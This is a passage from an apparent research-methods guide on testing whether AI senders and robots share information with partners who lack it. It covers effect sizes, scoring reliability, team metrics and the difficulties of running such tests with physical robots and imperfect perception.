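The test should report how often the sender tells partners in each arm, along with the effect. A sender that tells 50% of ignorant partners and 35% of informed ones has an effect of 0.15, and so does one that tells 95% and 80%. The first leaves half of the ignorant partners without help, while the second rarely does so but often tells partners what they already know.

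Two further versions of the test help to explain a low score. In one, the researcher asks the sender in a separate query what its partner knows. In the other, the researcher puts this information in the prompt, much as the panel did in the persuasion game by Moore and colleagues. In Ackerman's harder task, the average rose from 64% to 97% when the prompt listed what each player knew. The models could therefore choose the right action once they had this information. In a closely related check, models correctly said what a mistaken teammate believed 99.7% of the time, so answering a direct question correctly did not guarantee that they would use the answer.

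Readers also need to know how reliable the scoring is, so people who can't tell which version a message came from should classify a sample of the messages. Zhang's scoring program matched annotators' classifications on 773 of 782 replies, but it had to recognize only 12 places and 12 objects. Free conversation between robots is likely to be harder to score, particularly when a message gives directions without naming a room.

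A separate column should list team results, including the success rate, the episode length, and the number of messages and false statements. To measure them, the researcher lets the episode continue after the message. Szlatincsán and colleagues caution that better coordination isn't necessarily evidence that agents attribute mental states to each other, since their robots worked more efficiently just by reacting to shared information.

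### Testing physical robots

A physical episode can't restart from exactly the same state. Researchers would have to stage each scene again for every version, running the versions in random order and returning the objects and the partner to the same places each time. Repeats would take much longer, so a laboratory might do better with more scenes and fewer runs of each.

The sender also has to work out from its camera what its partner has seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot that does this for a person walking through a house. It maps the objects it sees, estimates which way the person's body is facing, and infers the person's likely path when they are out of sight. It then assumes the person noticed every mapped object in their field of view that wasn't behind a wall.

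In a simulated house where most objects had moved, the robot's estimate of where the person believed each object was had an average error of about 0.36 metres. That is accurate enough to tell rooms apart, but perhaps not neighbouring shelves. The simulated person also noticed everything in view, which real people don't. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot, but measured these errors only in simulation.

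Such mistakes shrink the measured effect. If the sender misreads the cue in 10% of runs in both arms, and otherwise conveys the fact at the rates in the example, the difference falls from 0.15 to 0.12 and the number of runs needed per arm rises from 167 to 263. If it misreads the cue in 20% of runs, the difference falls to 0.09 and the number rises to 470.

The main analysis should include runs in which the robot misjudged its partner. Dropping them would make a robot with poor perception look better than it is, and could leave different kinds of scenes in the two arms. A log of what the robot thought its partner had seen can help separate errors of perception from poor choices of message, as can the version that states the partner's knowledge outright.

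If the partner is another robot, its log shows what its camera detected. If the partner is a person, the researcher has to find out what they noticed. A head-mounted camera can't show that, and stopping to ask the person where the kettle is would draw their attention to it, so the researcher should ask only after the sender has had its chance to speak.
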